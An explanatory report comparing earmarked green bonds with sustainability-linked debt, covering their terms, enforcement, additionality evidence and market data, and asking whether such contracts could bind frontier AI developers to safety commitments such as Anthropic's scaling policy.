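# Earmarked debt and performance-linked debt as models for financing AI safety

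## Two ways to write a public purpose into a debt contract

In an ordinary debt contract, the borrower mainly promises to repay the money with interest. Over the past two decades, companies, governments and development banks have begun to add a promise about the environment or some other public good, in one of two ways. In *earmarked debt*, the borrower promises to spend the money, or an equal amount, on stated purposes. This is usually called use-of-proceeds debt, and the green bond is the main example. In *performance-linked debt*, the borrower may spend the money on anything, but the interest rate or some other term changes with the borrower's measured results. Today's performance-linked debt consists of sustainability-linked bonds and loans, so called because the results concern the environment, social matters or corporate governance.

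Both forms developed largely around climate change, but nothing about how they work limits them to it. A few writers on AI governance have proposed related contracts for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The public purpose would be AI safety, which means keeping such models from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. Whether either kind of debt could serve that purpose depends on details of how borrowing works.

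### The vocabulary of debt

A loan is money that a lender, usually a bank or a group of banks, provides under a private agreement. A bond is debt that the borrower, or issuer, divides into pieces and sells to many investors, who can resell them. The issuer repays the full sum (the principal) on a fixed date. A company can negotiate changes to a loan directly with its banks, but changing a bond is much harder because bondholders are scattered and often anonymous.

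The interest rate is the yearly charge for borrowing, as a percentage of the sum owed. A bond's interest payment is called the coupon. The rate on many loans is a market benchmark plus a margin, which is higher for borrowers who look less likely to repay. Lenders measure small differences in rates in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or $100,000 a year on a $1 billion debt.

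A covenant is a contractual promise the borrower makes beyond the promise to pay, such as to send the lender its accounts or not to sell its main assets. Lenders already write covenants into loans to AI companies. *The lucrative AI debt market*, by the law firm Sidley, describes financial covenants as promises to meet set financial thresholds, which lenders typically test every quarter or half-year. They serve mainly as an early warning, so that the lender can step in before the borrower misses a payment.

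A default is a breach serious enough to let the lender use the contract's strongest remedies, such as demanding immediate repayment in full. Failure to pay is the clearest example, but the two sides can agree that breaking a covenant also counts.

Recourse is the lender's right to collect from the borrower's general assets, not only from the project the loan paid for. If a company borrows with recourse to build a wind farm and the wind farm fails, the bank can collect from the rest of the company. Without recourse, the bank can claim only the wind farm.

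### One borrower, two promises

An imaginary power company borrows $1 billion for five years at 5%. It pays $50 million a year in interest, or $250 million over the term.

Suppose first that the company issues a green bond and promises to spend the billion dollars on wind farms. It tracks the spending and reports it to the investors. If the reports are honest, the investors know what their money bought. But the company promises nothing about its coal plants, and it may build another one with other funds. It might even have built the wind farms without the bond, in which case the bond only freed a billion dollars for something else. Economists call money fungible because one dollar can replace another. The interest rate stays at 5% however much electricity the wind farms produce.

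Now suppose the company issues a sustainability-linked bond instead. It promises to cut its emissions per unit of electricity, across all its plants, by 30% by the end of the third year. Emissions per unit are the measured quantity, called the indicator, and the 30% cut is the target. The company can spend the $1 billion on wind farms, on a coal plant or on buying back its own shares. If it misses the target, its interest rate rises by an agreed amount, called the step-up. With a step-up of 25 basis points, it would pay 5.25% for the last two years, an extra $2.5 million a year and $5 million in all.

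The performance promise covers the whole company, including its coal plants, while the earmark covers only a billion dollars of spending. But breaking the performance promise adds only 2% to the interest bill. The borrower also has more control over a spending promise, which it can keep by spending the money as agreed, than over its emissions, which depend partly on the weather, demand for power and luck. A company could make both promises in one contract.

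### Origins and present size

The European Investment Bank, the European Union's public lending bank, issued the first green bond on 4 July 2007 (Markets Media, 2017). It launched the bond in Luxembourg and named it a Climate Awareness Bond (European Investment Bank, 2017).

Performance-linked debt came a decade later, and began with a loan. In April 2017 the Dutch health technology company Philips agreed a €1 billion credit facility with 16 banks. According to the Dutch bank ING (2017), which designed the facility with Philips, the interest rate would fall if the company's sustainability rating from an outside firm, Sustainalytics, improved, and rise if it worsened. ING noted that, unlike with green loans and bonds, Philips could use the money for general corporate purposes. The lawyers Davies and Franklin thought it the first credit facility of its kind "to our knowledge". It replaced a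 €1.8 billion facility from which, by ING's account, Philips had never drawn any money. Companies often keep such credit lines in reserve, and linking interest to performance has very little effect on what a company pays if it has borrowed nothing.

The Italian energy company Enel applied the idea to bonds in September 2019, when it issued a $1.5 billion bond linked to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). UN Global Compact's *First SDG-linked bond raises US$ 1.5 billion* (2019) put investors' orders at almost three times the amount on offer. Next Finance's *Enel launches the world's first* reproduces the terms. Enel would pay 2.65% until September 2024. An auditor would check one sustainability target as of the end of 2021, and if Enel had missed it, the rate would rise by 25 basis points. The increase would come to $3.75 million a year for less than three years. Enel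 had already issued several green bonds, according to BNP Paribas' *Italian energy company issues groundbreaking SDG-linked bond*, so one company has used both forms.

Earmarked debt has stayed far ahead. By June 2026 issuers had sold $7.52 trillion of labelled bonds, according to the World Bank's *Labeled Sustainable Bonds* (2026). This is a running total since the market began, and it includes bonds that issuers have since repaid. The World Bank counts five main types: green, social, sustainability, transition and sustainability-linked bonds. Issuers earmark the proceeds of all of them except the sustainability-linked ones. In the second quarter of 2026 they sold $280 billion of labelled bonds, and green bonds made up 69% of that. (The World Bank also reports green shares of 72% in emerging markets and 75% in advanced ones. An overall share cannot lie below both, so "about seven tenths"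 is as precise as the figure allows.)

Sales of sustainability-linked bonds in that quarter were 65.6% lower than a year earlier, while sales of green bonds fell 5.5%. These figures cover only one quarter and exclude loans, where performance-linked debt started. Still, a proposal to use performance-linked debt in a new field would adopt a form that bond issuers have lately been abandoning.

Earmarked debt already funds more than environmental projects. In May 2026 Egypt raised $1 billion from its first sovereign social bond, whose proceeds must go to projects with a social benefit. In principle, a bond for AI safety research would extend earmarking to another purpose.

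### Why put AI safety into a contract

Frontier developers already make safety promises, but most are not made to any particular party. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In the early versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models reached a new level of capability before it had the matching safeguards.

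Anthropic dropped that undertaking on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Its reason is that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It kept narrower promises to delay, which apply if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors can show strong safeguards.

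This was arguably the right decision. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it, partly because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

For the design of a contract, though, the important point is that the policy's own rules require no outsider's consent to a change. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's own governance. The version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps online lists three more revisions between 2 April and 26 May 2026. Not all of them loosened the policy. One gave the trust the power to approve the choice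 of external reviewers. But Anthropic can loosen the policy through the same internal process it uses to tighten it.

In a debt contract, a second party has to agree to changes. The Chancery Lane Project's *Sustainability-Linked Loans* (2024), a set of model clauses for English law that the project no longer maintains, lets the borrower amend its sustainability strategy only with the written consent of a majority of its lenders, who must not withhold it unreasonably. For breaches of the sustainability provisions, the drafters suggest a default, a higher margin or the loss of the "sustainability-linked" label, and they warn that the threat of default may put borrowers off ambitious targets. Replacing "sustainability strategy" with "safety policy" would produce a rough first draft of an AI clause. The model clauses show what lenders could ask for, but they are not evidence that lenders usually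 ask for it.

Requiring a lender's consent may not protect a safety policy much, because the lender wants its money back and may readily agree to a weaker policy if faster releases bring in more revenue. The promise also ends when the borrower repays. A contract with one developer does nothing about rivals who have promised nothing, which was the difficulty Anthropic cited. The contract does make it harder, or at least more awkward, for a developer to change its mind, which seems worth having but is well short of a guarantee.

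Measurement may be the harder problem. In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that its pre-set capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Some models came close to a threshold, and the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. An interest rate that depends on such a threshold would invite a dispute each time a model came close. Under the model clauses, the two sides negotiate for up to 60 days when a target becomes outdated, and the loan loses its label if they cannot agree. Because AI models change so fast, a lender might be in those negotiations almost constantly.

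Promises about money are easier to check than promises about conduct. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for the safety goals it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". A minimum investment would be similar to an earmark. The abandoned pause pledge was a promise about the conduct of the whole company, so its closest equivalent in the debt market is performance-linked debt.

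### Whether any AI safety debt exists

Web and news searches up to December 2026 found no bond or loan with AI safety terms, only proposals. The searches did not cover developers' own loan agreements, where a lender could have obtained a safety covenant without announcing it. Any example of either contract applied to AI safety is therefore only illustrative for now.

The nearest real deal is a loan to AirTrunk, a data-centre operator. Euromoney's *AirTrunk converts to 1.55bn sustainability loan* describes how the company turned an existing loan into a sustainability-linked one in 2021. The loan's indicators cover energy efficiency, carbon neutrality, and diversity and inclusion. None concerns what the AI models running in a data centre might do.

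The most developed proposal, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), is for AI catastrophe bonds, modeled on the bonds that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a coupon. If a defined AI disaster occurs, some or all of the money goes to cover the damage and the investors lose it; otherwise they get it back. The coupon would consist of a base rate plus a surcharge tied to an independent index of the developer's safety practices, so that safer developers pay less. This surcharge is effectively performance-linked pricing. The paper's guess is that a developer would pay 10% to 14% a year on the sum covered, and that five large developers paying about $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

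Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose a similar instrument, the AI risk bond, which relies more on investors' own judgement. Investors would demand a higher return from a developer whose systems seemed more harmful or less predictable, and the higher cost of capital would push the developer to be more cautious.

Neither instrument would finance a developer in the ordinary sense. The money sits in reserve against a disaster, so the developer cannot spend it, even on safety research, and its coupon payments buy insurance. Ordinary debt could also have a price that responds to safety, but the size of that price is harder to carry over, because investors in a catastrophe bond are paid for the risk of losing their entire investment.

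Catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks are the closest existing market, but Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reported in September that no sponsor had brought one to the main institutional market so far that year. He attributed this to conditions in the wider insurance and reinsurance market, and his headline lists AI risk as "a future factor".

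## How green bonds earmark money, and whether the earmark changes anything

Most green bonds follow the Green Bond Principles, voluntary rules published by the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade association whose members include banks, fund managers and bond issuers. ICMA's *Taskforce on Official Standards and the Green Bond Principles* (2026) puts green bond issuance at over $4 trillion by the end of 2025, with more than 97% of it referring to the Principles.

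The current edition of ICMA's *Green Bond Principles* (2025) has four components: eligible projects, the process for selecting them, the management of the money, and reporting. As an example, suppose a utility sells a €300 million green bond to pay for wind farms.

### From the sale to the yearly report

The utility first describes the eligible projects in the bond's legal documents. ICMA lists ten broad categories, such as renewable energy, clean transport and green buildings, but the list is open-ended. A project should have clear environmental benefits, which the issuer assesses. Eligible spending can include "other related and supporting expenditures, such as R&D", so the utility could count research into better turbines as well as the turbines themselves. This is a useful precedent for earmarking money for safety research.

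The issuer then tells investors what environmental goals the projects serve, how it decides that a project qualifies, and how it handles any social or environmental risks the project creates. ICMA leaves the selection process to the issuer.

Once the money arrives, the utility should credit it to a sub-account, move it to a sub-portfolio, or track it in some other appropriate way. But ICMA lets the issuer do this with either the proceeds themselves or "an amount equal to these net proceeds", so the utility can put the €300 million in the same bank account as its other cash and use it the next day to pay wages. It keeps its promise if its records match the bond to €300 million of spending on wind farms. This is sensible because large companies usually manage their cash centrally, and requiring the utility to set aside the original euros would leave a lot of money idle during the years it takes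 to build a wind farm.

A green bond can also refinance existing projects. The utility could use its bond to repay the bank loan behind a wind farm that has been running for two years. ICMA recommends that issuers estimate how much of the money will go to refinancing and state a look-back period, meaning how old the refinanced projects may be, but it sets no maximum. Companies often build with short-term bank loans and replace them with long-term bonds later, so refinancing is not suspect in itself. In this case, though, the wind farm was already running when the investor bought the bond.

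The last component is a report that the utility produces each year until it has allocated all the money. It lists the projects, the amounts and the expected impact. If confidentiality or competition prevents an issuer from giving these details, it can report in general terms, for instance by giving the percentage of the money allocated to each type of project. A bond that only refinances finished wind farms might need just one report, because the utility can allocate the whole sum at once.

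ICMA recommends an outside review before the sale and an outside check of the accounts afterwards, but requires neither. *The European Green Bond Market and the Path Forward* (Hunt, 2026) found that, among US corporate green bonds issued between mid-2019 and mid-2022, about 90% had some report after the sale that a researcher could find, about 70% had one that a third party had certified, and about 60% had one broken down by project. *Green Bond Reporting* (Hunt, 2024) found that the quality of reporting before the sale was in some respects negatively correlated with its quality afterwards, so good documentation before the sale does not guarantee good reports later.

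### Where repayment comes from

A green bond's contract sets out who repays investors separately from the earmark, which governs how the money is spent. ICMA distinguishes four legal types of green bond by who is responsible for repayment.

An ordinary green bond, which ICMA calls a standard green use of proceeds bond, is unsecured and gives investors full recourse to the issuer. Lam and Wurgler (2024) note in *Green Bonds* that US corporate green bonds rank equally with the same company's ordinary bonds and have the same recourse and rating. Investors therefore take on the risk of the company rather than the risk of the project the bond funds.

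Investors in a green revenue bond have no recourse to the issuer. They rely on a pledged stream of income, such as fees or taxes, which need not come from the projects the bond pays for. A green project bond exposes investors directly to the risk of one or more projects, with or without a further claim on the issuer. A secured green bond gives investors a prior claim on particular assets. These may be the funded projects or something else the issuer owns, and the issuer should make clear which. ICMA also rules out counting the same project under both a secured green bond and another green financing.

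The type of bond affects how closely lenders will watch the spending. If repayment depends on a single wind farm, the lender has a financial reason to check that it gets built. Often the project also sits in its own company, which has little else to spend the money on. Holders of a standard green bond may care whether the utility builds wind farms or an office tower, but they get the same interest either way.

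### If the issuer breaks the promise

If an issuer breaks a covenant in an ordinary bond and does not repair the breach in time, it defaults, and a trustee usually enforces the terms for all the bondholders. Most green bonds contain no covenant on how the issuer uses the money, so misusing it does not put the issuer in default.

Curtis, Weidemaier and Gulati (2023), in *Green Bonds; Empty Promises*, read the terms of more than 1,000 corporate, municipal, sovereign and supranational bonds issued between 2012 and 2022. In a 2021 bond, for example, Hungary stated that it intended to spend the money on green projects but was "under no legal obligation to do so". Such disclaimers became more common over the decade. According to the researchers' figures, reported in Axios' *The trillion-dollar greenwashing market* (2023), 28% of the bonds from 2022 had wording that held the issuer to a green promise,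 while 61% expressly disclaimed any duty to invest the money in a green way. A review of the article on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, quotes the finding that none of the bonds expressly makes a broken green promise an event of default.

The commitments in more recent American bonds look even weaker. Hunt (2026), in *Enforcing Green-Bond Commitments*, searched for the documents of all 42 US corporate green bonds issued in the year to May 2024. He found 16 indentures (the contracts between issuer and trustee) and 26 prospectuses, and none contained a binding promise about green spending. Most of the prospectuses stated that failing to spend the money on green projects would not be a default. Hunt warns that the survey is not conclusive because he could not find documents for every bond. Three bonds from one issuer did include a covenant that barred the company from using the money for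 business with the targets of sanctions, so lawyers evidently know how to write a binding clause on the use of proceeds.

Fraud law generally does not help investors if a company honestly planned to build wind farms with the bond money and then changed its mind. In the United States, a fraud claim generally requires a statement that was false or misleading when the issuer made it, and often proof that the issuer intended to deceive.

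Earmarking has sometimes failed. The developers of Destiny USA, a shopping mall in Syracuse, New York, raised money through tax-exempt bonds under a federal programme for new energy technology. They reportedly promised enough solar panels to cover six football fields, a record-breaking fuel cell installation and a biofuel generator. They provided none of these and blamed changed economic conditions.

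Still, cases like this seem to be rare. Lam and Wurgler know of no allegation that any issuer in their sample diverted the money, and Curtis and colleagues do not accuse issuers of breaking their word. One explanation is that issuers want to protect their reputations. Another is that the promise is easy to keep, since a utility that builds wind farms every year will always have €300 million of eligible spending to point to.

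Curtis and colleagues also interviewed more than fifty lawyers, bankers, investors and officials. Many of them opposed legal liability for green promises, arguing that it would raise costs and destroy the market. Curtis and colleagues ask why anyone should care whether a market survives if it depends on nobody having to commit to anything. The question is a little harsh, since a non-binding plan can still be informative, but it is fair to ask it of anyone who describes green bonds as a commitment.

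Hunt would give investors a put, which lets them sell the bond back to the issuer if the money does not go to green projects. Investors who prefer to keep the bond would instead get a step-up in interest or principal. He avoids making misuse a default because cross-default clauses let lenders call in a borrower's other debts when it defaults on one. A dispute over some wind farms could then bankrupt a healthy utility, so a sensible treasurer would not agree to such a term.

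Hunt also expects bondholders to disagree about calling a default. He looked at the ten bonds with the best ownership data and found that funds with a sustainability label held on average at least 3.7% of each, against at least 25% for other funds and 21% for insurers. Most of these investors probably want their interest payments and would see no point in a dispute over turbines. A put lets the minority who do care sell their bonds back to the issuer without needing the others to agree.

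### What the European standard adds

Since December 2024, issuers have been able to use a stricter, voluntary label. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2631* (2023) reserves the name "European Green Bond" for bonds that meet a set of legal requirements.

The main difference is what counts as green. The issuer must spend the money in line with the EU taxonomy, a legal classification of sustainable activities, many of which have detailed technical criteria. Hunt gives the example of cement, for which the limit is 0.722 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of grey clinker. Up to 15% of the money may go to activities that have no technical criteria yet or to certain kinds of international aid.

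The utility would also need a positive opinion from an outside reviewer before the sale. It would then have to publish a yearly report on how it had allocated the money, have a reviewer check that report once it had allocated all of it, and publish at least one report on the environmental impact. Reviewers have to register with the European Securities and Markets Authority, which can fine them €20,000 to €200,000 for breaking the rules, or more if they profited from the breach.

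National authorities can also fine issuers, by Hunt's account up to 0.5% of annual turnover. For a utility with revenue of €10 billion, that would be €50 million, a sixth of the bond. The fine may not cover misuse of the money, however. Hunt points out that the penalties apply to breaches of the duties to publish and report, not to breaches of the article that requires green spending. An issuer that misspent the money and honestly reported it could argue that it had committed no punishable offence. He thinks the better reading is that misuse is punishable. Either way, the regulation does not require issuers to give bondholders any contractual remedy.

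The EU also doesn't require new projects. A bond can cover operating costs from no more than three years before its sale, but the regulation sets no such limit for fixed assets such as wind farms. An issuer can choose a portfolio approach, showing that its qualifying assets are worth more than its outstanding European Green Bonds. A utility that already owned €2 billion of qualifying wind farms could sell the €300 million bond without building another turbine.

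Take-up of the EU's green bond standard has been respectable. Stone's *'Early momentum is encouraging'* reports over €22 billion of issuance in the first year, and AFME's *ESG Finance Report 2Q26* (2026), from the trade body for Europe's wholesale financial markets, counts 29 bonds in the first half of 2026. The European Commission itself has not used the standard, though it had issued €78 billion of green bonds by early December 2025. According to the research institute IEEFA's *EU Green Bond Standard* (2026), the Commission had set its own criteria before the taxonomy existed, and a large part of its bonds would not meet the standard. Many banks have stayed away because they cannot apply one of the tests for newer buildings to mortgages outside the EU. ING explains that the test relies on an energy standard that exists only in the EU.

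### Money that the issuer would have spent anyway

Suppose now that an issuer is entirely honest and every reviewer is satisfied. Investors know that €300 million went to wind farms. They may still want to know whether there are more wind farms than there would have been without the bond. That quantity is the bond's additionality:

additionality = actual spending − spending that would have happened anyway

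Suppose the utility had already planned to spend €500 million on wind farms, paid for out of profits and ordinary debt, before it considered a green bond. It then sells the €300 million bond and spends the same €500 million on wind farms. Every euro of the bond is properly allocated, and no audit of the bond would find anything wrong, because the utility has more than enough eligible spending to match it. But the additionality is zero, because the utility would have spent €500 million on wind farms anyway. Since money is fungible, the utility now needs only €200 million from its other sources and can use the remaining €300 million for a gas plant, a dividend or the repayment of old debt.

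If the utility instead spends €560 million, the additionality is €60 million, or 20 cents for each euro of the bond. The allocation report could list the same €300 million of wind farms in either case.

Nobody can observe the second term in the formula, which is what the utility would have spent without the bond. The old plan of €500 million is an estimate of it. If turbine prices had fallen since that plan, the utility might have expanded to €560 million with ordinary debt, in which case the bond did not cause the extra €60 million. Neither ICMA's Principles nor the EU's rules on allocation require an issuer to state this figure. An earmark that required it would have the utility promise to spend €560 million in total, against a published plan of €500 million, and the auditor would check the total.

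A green bond could raise spending if it were cheaper than ordinary debt, since some wind farms that lose money at 5% interest would be worth building at 4.5%. This price advantage, called the greenium, is tiny. Hunt's survey of the research includes a 2024 study by Caramichael and Rapp, who found an average advantage of 6 basis points for euro-denominated corporate bonds and no significant one for American issuers. AFME put the premium on bonds with environmental, social or governance labels at 0.44 basis points at the end of June 2026, down from 1.27 three months earlier. On €300 million, 6 basis points is worth €180,000 a year and 0.44 basis points about €13,000. Either saving seems far too small to lead a utility to build another €60 million of wind farms.

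### Where the proceeds went

Lam and Wurgler made the most detailed attempt to trace the money. They studied each US issuer's first green bond, reasoning that a first issue gets the most scrutiny and is most likely to fund something new. Their sample had 86 companies, with bonds from 2013 to 2022, and 109 municipal issuers such as water authorities and school districts, with bonds from 2013 to 2016 and 2020. They read offering documents, company reports and sometimes the minutes of community meetings, and they contacted companies whose public documents were unclear. They could confidently classify the spending of 60 companies, whose bonds had raised about $33 billion, and 95 municipal issuers, whose bonds had raised about $8.6 billion.

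They sorted the money into five levels, according to how far it departed from what the issuer had done before.

| What the money did | Companies | Municipal issuers |
|---|---|---|
| Refinanced ordinary debt | 30% | 45% |
| Bought an existing green asset | 3% | 2% |
| Expanded a project already under way | 32% | 26% |
| Started a new project of a familiar kind | 33% | 25% |
| Started a project with a novel green feature | 2% | 2% |

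The biotechnology company Amgen, for example, used part of its first green bond to begin replacing its sales representatives' petrol cars with electric ones, which counted as novel. The chip company ADI paid for a headquarters with a "gold" environmental rating, but one of its Irish buildings already had that rating, so this was a new project of a familiar kind. Duke Realty spent some of its bond money on three existing certified buildings. This moved green buildings from their previous owners to Duke, with little or no effect on the environment overall.

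The 2% in the bottom row is the share of green bond money that funded something novel, not the share that was additional. Lam and Wurgler measured novelty because researchers can look up past practice. If a utility builds €60 million of extra wind farms because of its bond, all of that money is additional, but it would land in the fourth row if the utility had built wind farms before. Amgen's electric cars counted as novel, but the company might have bought them with ordinary debt. Lam and Wurgler write that no arrow of causality runs from bond to project, since money is fungible and most issuers can borrow in other ways.

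The top row is the more damaging one. When a green bond repays an ordinary bond, the only immediate change is the label on the debt. One defender of the market, in InvestmentNews' *Green bonds are failing to drive real change, report claims*, argues that green bonds make it cheaper to refinance green projects and so encourage companies to start more of them. This is plausible, since a developer that knows it can refinance a finished wind farm on good terms will be more willing to build the next one. But the argument works only if green refinancing is noticeably cheaper than ordinary refinancing, and on the figures above it is not.

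Mao (2023) compared green with conventional bonds from non-financial companies around the world and found somewhat more encouraging results. Issuers spend green money more slowly, do not use it for payouts to shareholders, and are less likely to use it to refinance old debt. This is compatible with Lam and Wurgler's 30%, since companies may use ordinary bonds for refinancing even more. The results suggest that issuers take the earmark seriously in their accounting, but issuers may still have paid shareholders with other money that the bond freed up.

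Investors do not seem to reward additionality by paying more for bonds that fund something new. Lam and Wurgler found 20 municipal offerings in which the issuer sold green and ordinary bonds on the same day with the same maturities. In 13 of the 20, the yields were identical, and the small differences in the rest were unrelated to how novel the projects were. The largest green bond funds also readily held bonds that only refinanced old debt.

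### Projects and companies give different answers

Studies of emissions seem at first to contradict all this. Much of the conflict disappears once it is clear what each of them compares.

Some researchers study the projects that green bonds fund. *The Carbon Footprint of Green Bonds* (2026) reports that each €1 million of the average green bond is associated with about 27 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and about 271 tonnes of avoided emissions, and that every bond in the sample avoided some. Avoided emissions depend on a baseline, which varies by country and type of project. For a wind farm, the usual baseline is the power that the grid would otherwise have supplied.

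That is a good way to find out whether wind farms are better than the alternative, but it doesn't show whether the bond caused them to be built. At the study's average rate, the utility's €300 million bond would get credit for avoiding about 81,000 tonnes. If only €60 million of the spending was additional, the bond contributed about 16,000 tonnes of that reduction, and if the utility would have built everything anyway, it contributed nothing.

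*Corporate green bonds* (Flammer, 2021) looks at the whole company, using bonds issued worldwide between 2013 and 2018. Flammer paired each green bond issuer with a company in the same country and industry that had issued an ordinary bond in the same year, choosing the one that looked most similar beforehand. After the sale, the green issuers' carbon emissions fell and their environmental ratings rose compared with those of the matched companies.

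Flammer does not conclude that the bonds caused the improvement. In her data, the average green bond from a listed company raised $0.26 billion, less than 1% of the average issuer's $33.5 billion in assets. Even if all of that money were additional, it would probably be too little to shift the whole firm's emissions. Other things these companies were doing at the time must therefore explain a good deal of her result.

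A study of projects can credit a green bond with wind farms that would have been built anyway. A study of companies can measure the effects of a whole climate strategy, of which the bond was a small part. Both can therefore show large benefits even when the bond produced no additional ones.

Mao tested whether issuing green bonds causes companies to reduce the intensity of their greenhouse gas emissions. In standard comparisons with other companies over time, those that issued green bonds did reduce it. Mao then used the market-wide greenium as what economists call an instrument. When investors everywhere pay a little more for green bonds, some companies will issue one for that reason, whatever their own climate plans. If the bonds cause the reductions, these companies should reduce their emissions intensity too. Using this test, Mao could not attribute the improvement to the bonds. The test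 may have missed a modest effect, though, because a price advantage of a few basis points gives companies only a weak incentive to issue green bonds.

### The earmark as a signal

Flammer argues that a green bond works as a signal. Managers know more about their company's plans than investors do, and investors will believe a claim about those plans if it would be hard for a company without such plans to imitate. A green bond ties up a large sum, takes managerial effort and often involves an outside certifier, who can withdraw the certificate. In the days around the announcement, issuers' shares rose 0.49% more than would otherwise be expected. The rise was larger for certified bonds and for companies issuing their first one. Long-term and green investors also owned more of these companies afterwards.

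This account fits well with low additionality. A utility with €500 million of wind farms already in its plans can issue a green bond at almost no cost, while a company with no eligible projects would have to find some first. The bond therefore gives investors accurate information about the utility's plans even if it doesn't change them. This helps investors identify the utilities that are building wind farms, but is much less useful to investors who want more wind farms built.

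A signal could still change behaviour indirectly. The utility may find it embarrassing to drop plans it has announced to the bond market, and its new green shareholders may press it to go further. Flammer's findings are consistent with this indirect effect but do not show how large it is.

The signal may also be weak. Lam and Wurgler repeated the share price test on 52 US corporate green bonds and found a modest average reaction that was not statistically significant. Hunt notes that in Flammer's own data the reaction is small and insignificant for bonds issued after a company's first. Certification, which is part of what makes the signal costly, has also become less common in Europe. By Hunt's count, the Climate Bonds Initiative, the non-profit certifier whose procedure Flammer describes, certified 16 green bonds from eurozone companies in 2019 and one in 2024.

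The EU standard may take over that role as a signal, since it is expensive to fake. Florence School of Banking and Finance's *The EU Green Bond Standard after its first year* finds that the early issuers seem to be companies that could comply relatively cheaply, partly because their activities already matched the taxonomy. A good signal should pick out these companies, but they also had the least to change.

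## How performance-linked debt prices the results of a whole company

An investor who wants a utility to pollute less, but doesn't mind which projects the money pays for, can buy a bond tied to the utility's emissions. The imaginary power company's five-year, $1 billion bond commits it to cutting emissions per unit of electricity by 30% by the end of the third year. If it misses that target, the bond's interest rate rises by 25 basis points.

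ICMA's *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles* (2024) and the Loan Market Association's *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025) are voluntary rules for writing such contracts. The Loan Market Association (LMA) represents the loan market in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. ICMA states that issuers are meant to use the proceeds for general purposes, and the LMA expects the same of most loans.

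### From the indicator to the interest rate

The company starts by choosing an indicator. ICMA wants the indicator to be material to the issuer's core strategy and overall business, under management's control, and possible for an outsider to verify and compare with a benchmark. Without a materiality rule, a company could choose an indicator that matters little to its business. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) mentions Amedes, a German medical diagnostics company that tried to arrange a loan linked to the share of electric vehicles in its fleet and the accident rate of its employees.

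Even a material indicator can mislead. If the power company cut its emissions per unit by 30% while selling 50% more electricity, its total emissions would rise by 5%. Lefournier (2023), in *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, notes that the oil company TotalEnergies reported a falling carbon intensity between 2015 and 2019 while its emissions grew.

The requirement of management control is hard to meet because the most important results often depend partly on other people. When Air France-KLM missed an emissions target in its bonds, it blamed late deliveries of new aircraft and longer flight times caused by geopolitics, according to Sustainable Investor's *Missed Targets Show a Debt Market in Transition*. Ratings by outside firms, like the one in the Philips loan of 2017, pose the same problem. The LMA's *Guidance on Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025) warns that borrowers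 may have little direct influence on these ratings, since the rating firm can change its method. A borrower has much more control over its own spending, and the LMA accepts the green share of a company's investment as an indicator, but it cautions that more green investment does not guarantee lower emissions.

ICMA also recommends at least three years of past data on the indicator, verified by an outsider if the company has not published them before. This lets investors compare the target with the existing trend. Suppose the power company's emissions per unit had already been falling by 10% a year. Three more years at that pace would bring a cut of 27%, so the company would need to do very little extra to reach the 30% target. Without the past data, 30% might look ambitious. The LMA also recommends three years of data, but says a lack of history should not keep a borrower out. That exception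 would matter in AI safety, where few indicators have existed for three years.

The target should go beyond "business as usual" and, for loans, also beyond what the law requires. Companies can justify a target by their own record, their competitors' results, or a scientific scenario. Business as usual is as hard to observe here as it was for green bonds. Investors now have to judge whether the target, rather than the spending, goes beyond it, but they at least have past data to argue from.

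Lenders normally want a target for each year of a loan, while a bond may have only one. Some borrowers sign a loan before they have agreed on any targets. The LMA allows this if they agree on targets within 12 months, but they may not call the loan sustainability-linked until they do.

The parties then compare the indicator with the target on the observation date. *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) describes a seven-year bond that Enel sold in October 2020 at a 1% interest rate. Enel promised that renewables would make up 60% of its generating capacity by 2022. It reported 63%, so the rate stayed at 1%. Because the bond had a single threshold, Enel would have paid 1.25% until 2027 whether it had reported 59% or 40%.

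An independent reviewer, typically an auditor or a consultant, then has to check the figure. ICMA only recommends outside reviews for green bonds, but for performance-linked debt it treats verification as a necessary part of the contract, at least once a year and whenever the result could change the payments. Bond issuers should publish the verification. Loan borrowers must show it to their lenders but can often keep it from everyone else, which makes loans harder to study.

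The last component is the change in the interest rate. Berrada and colleagues identified 336 bonds issued between December 2018 and February 2022. Almost 95% had a step-up, meaning the rate rises if the issuer misses its target, and about 2% had a reduction for meeting it. Loan margins often move in both directions. ICMA asks only that the change be "commensurate and meaningful" relative to the bond's original terms and gives no number, but 25 basis points has become the market norm. It was the median step-up in the sample, and the average was 31. ABN AMRO's *Sustainability-linked bond market at a crossroads* finds no clear rationale for 25.

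### Missing the target is not a default

The contract sets out in advance what a company must pay if it misses its target, so a miss is not a breach. The Greek utility PPC missed a 2022 target on €775 million of bonds, and the interest rate on them rose by 50 basis points. S&P Global (2023) put the cost at an extra €4 million a year until the bonds matured in 2026. Enel later missed a target for the emissions intensity of its power generation. According to the pensions publication IPE, this raised the rate by 25 basis points on ten bonds, which made up roughly a third of the €29.5 billion of such debt that Enel had issued. The increase comes to about €25 million a year.

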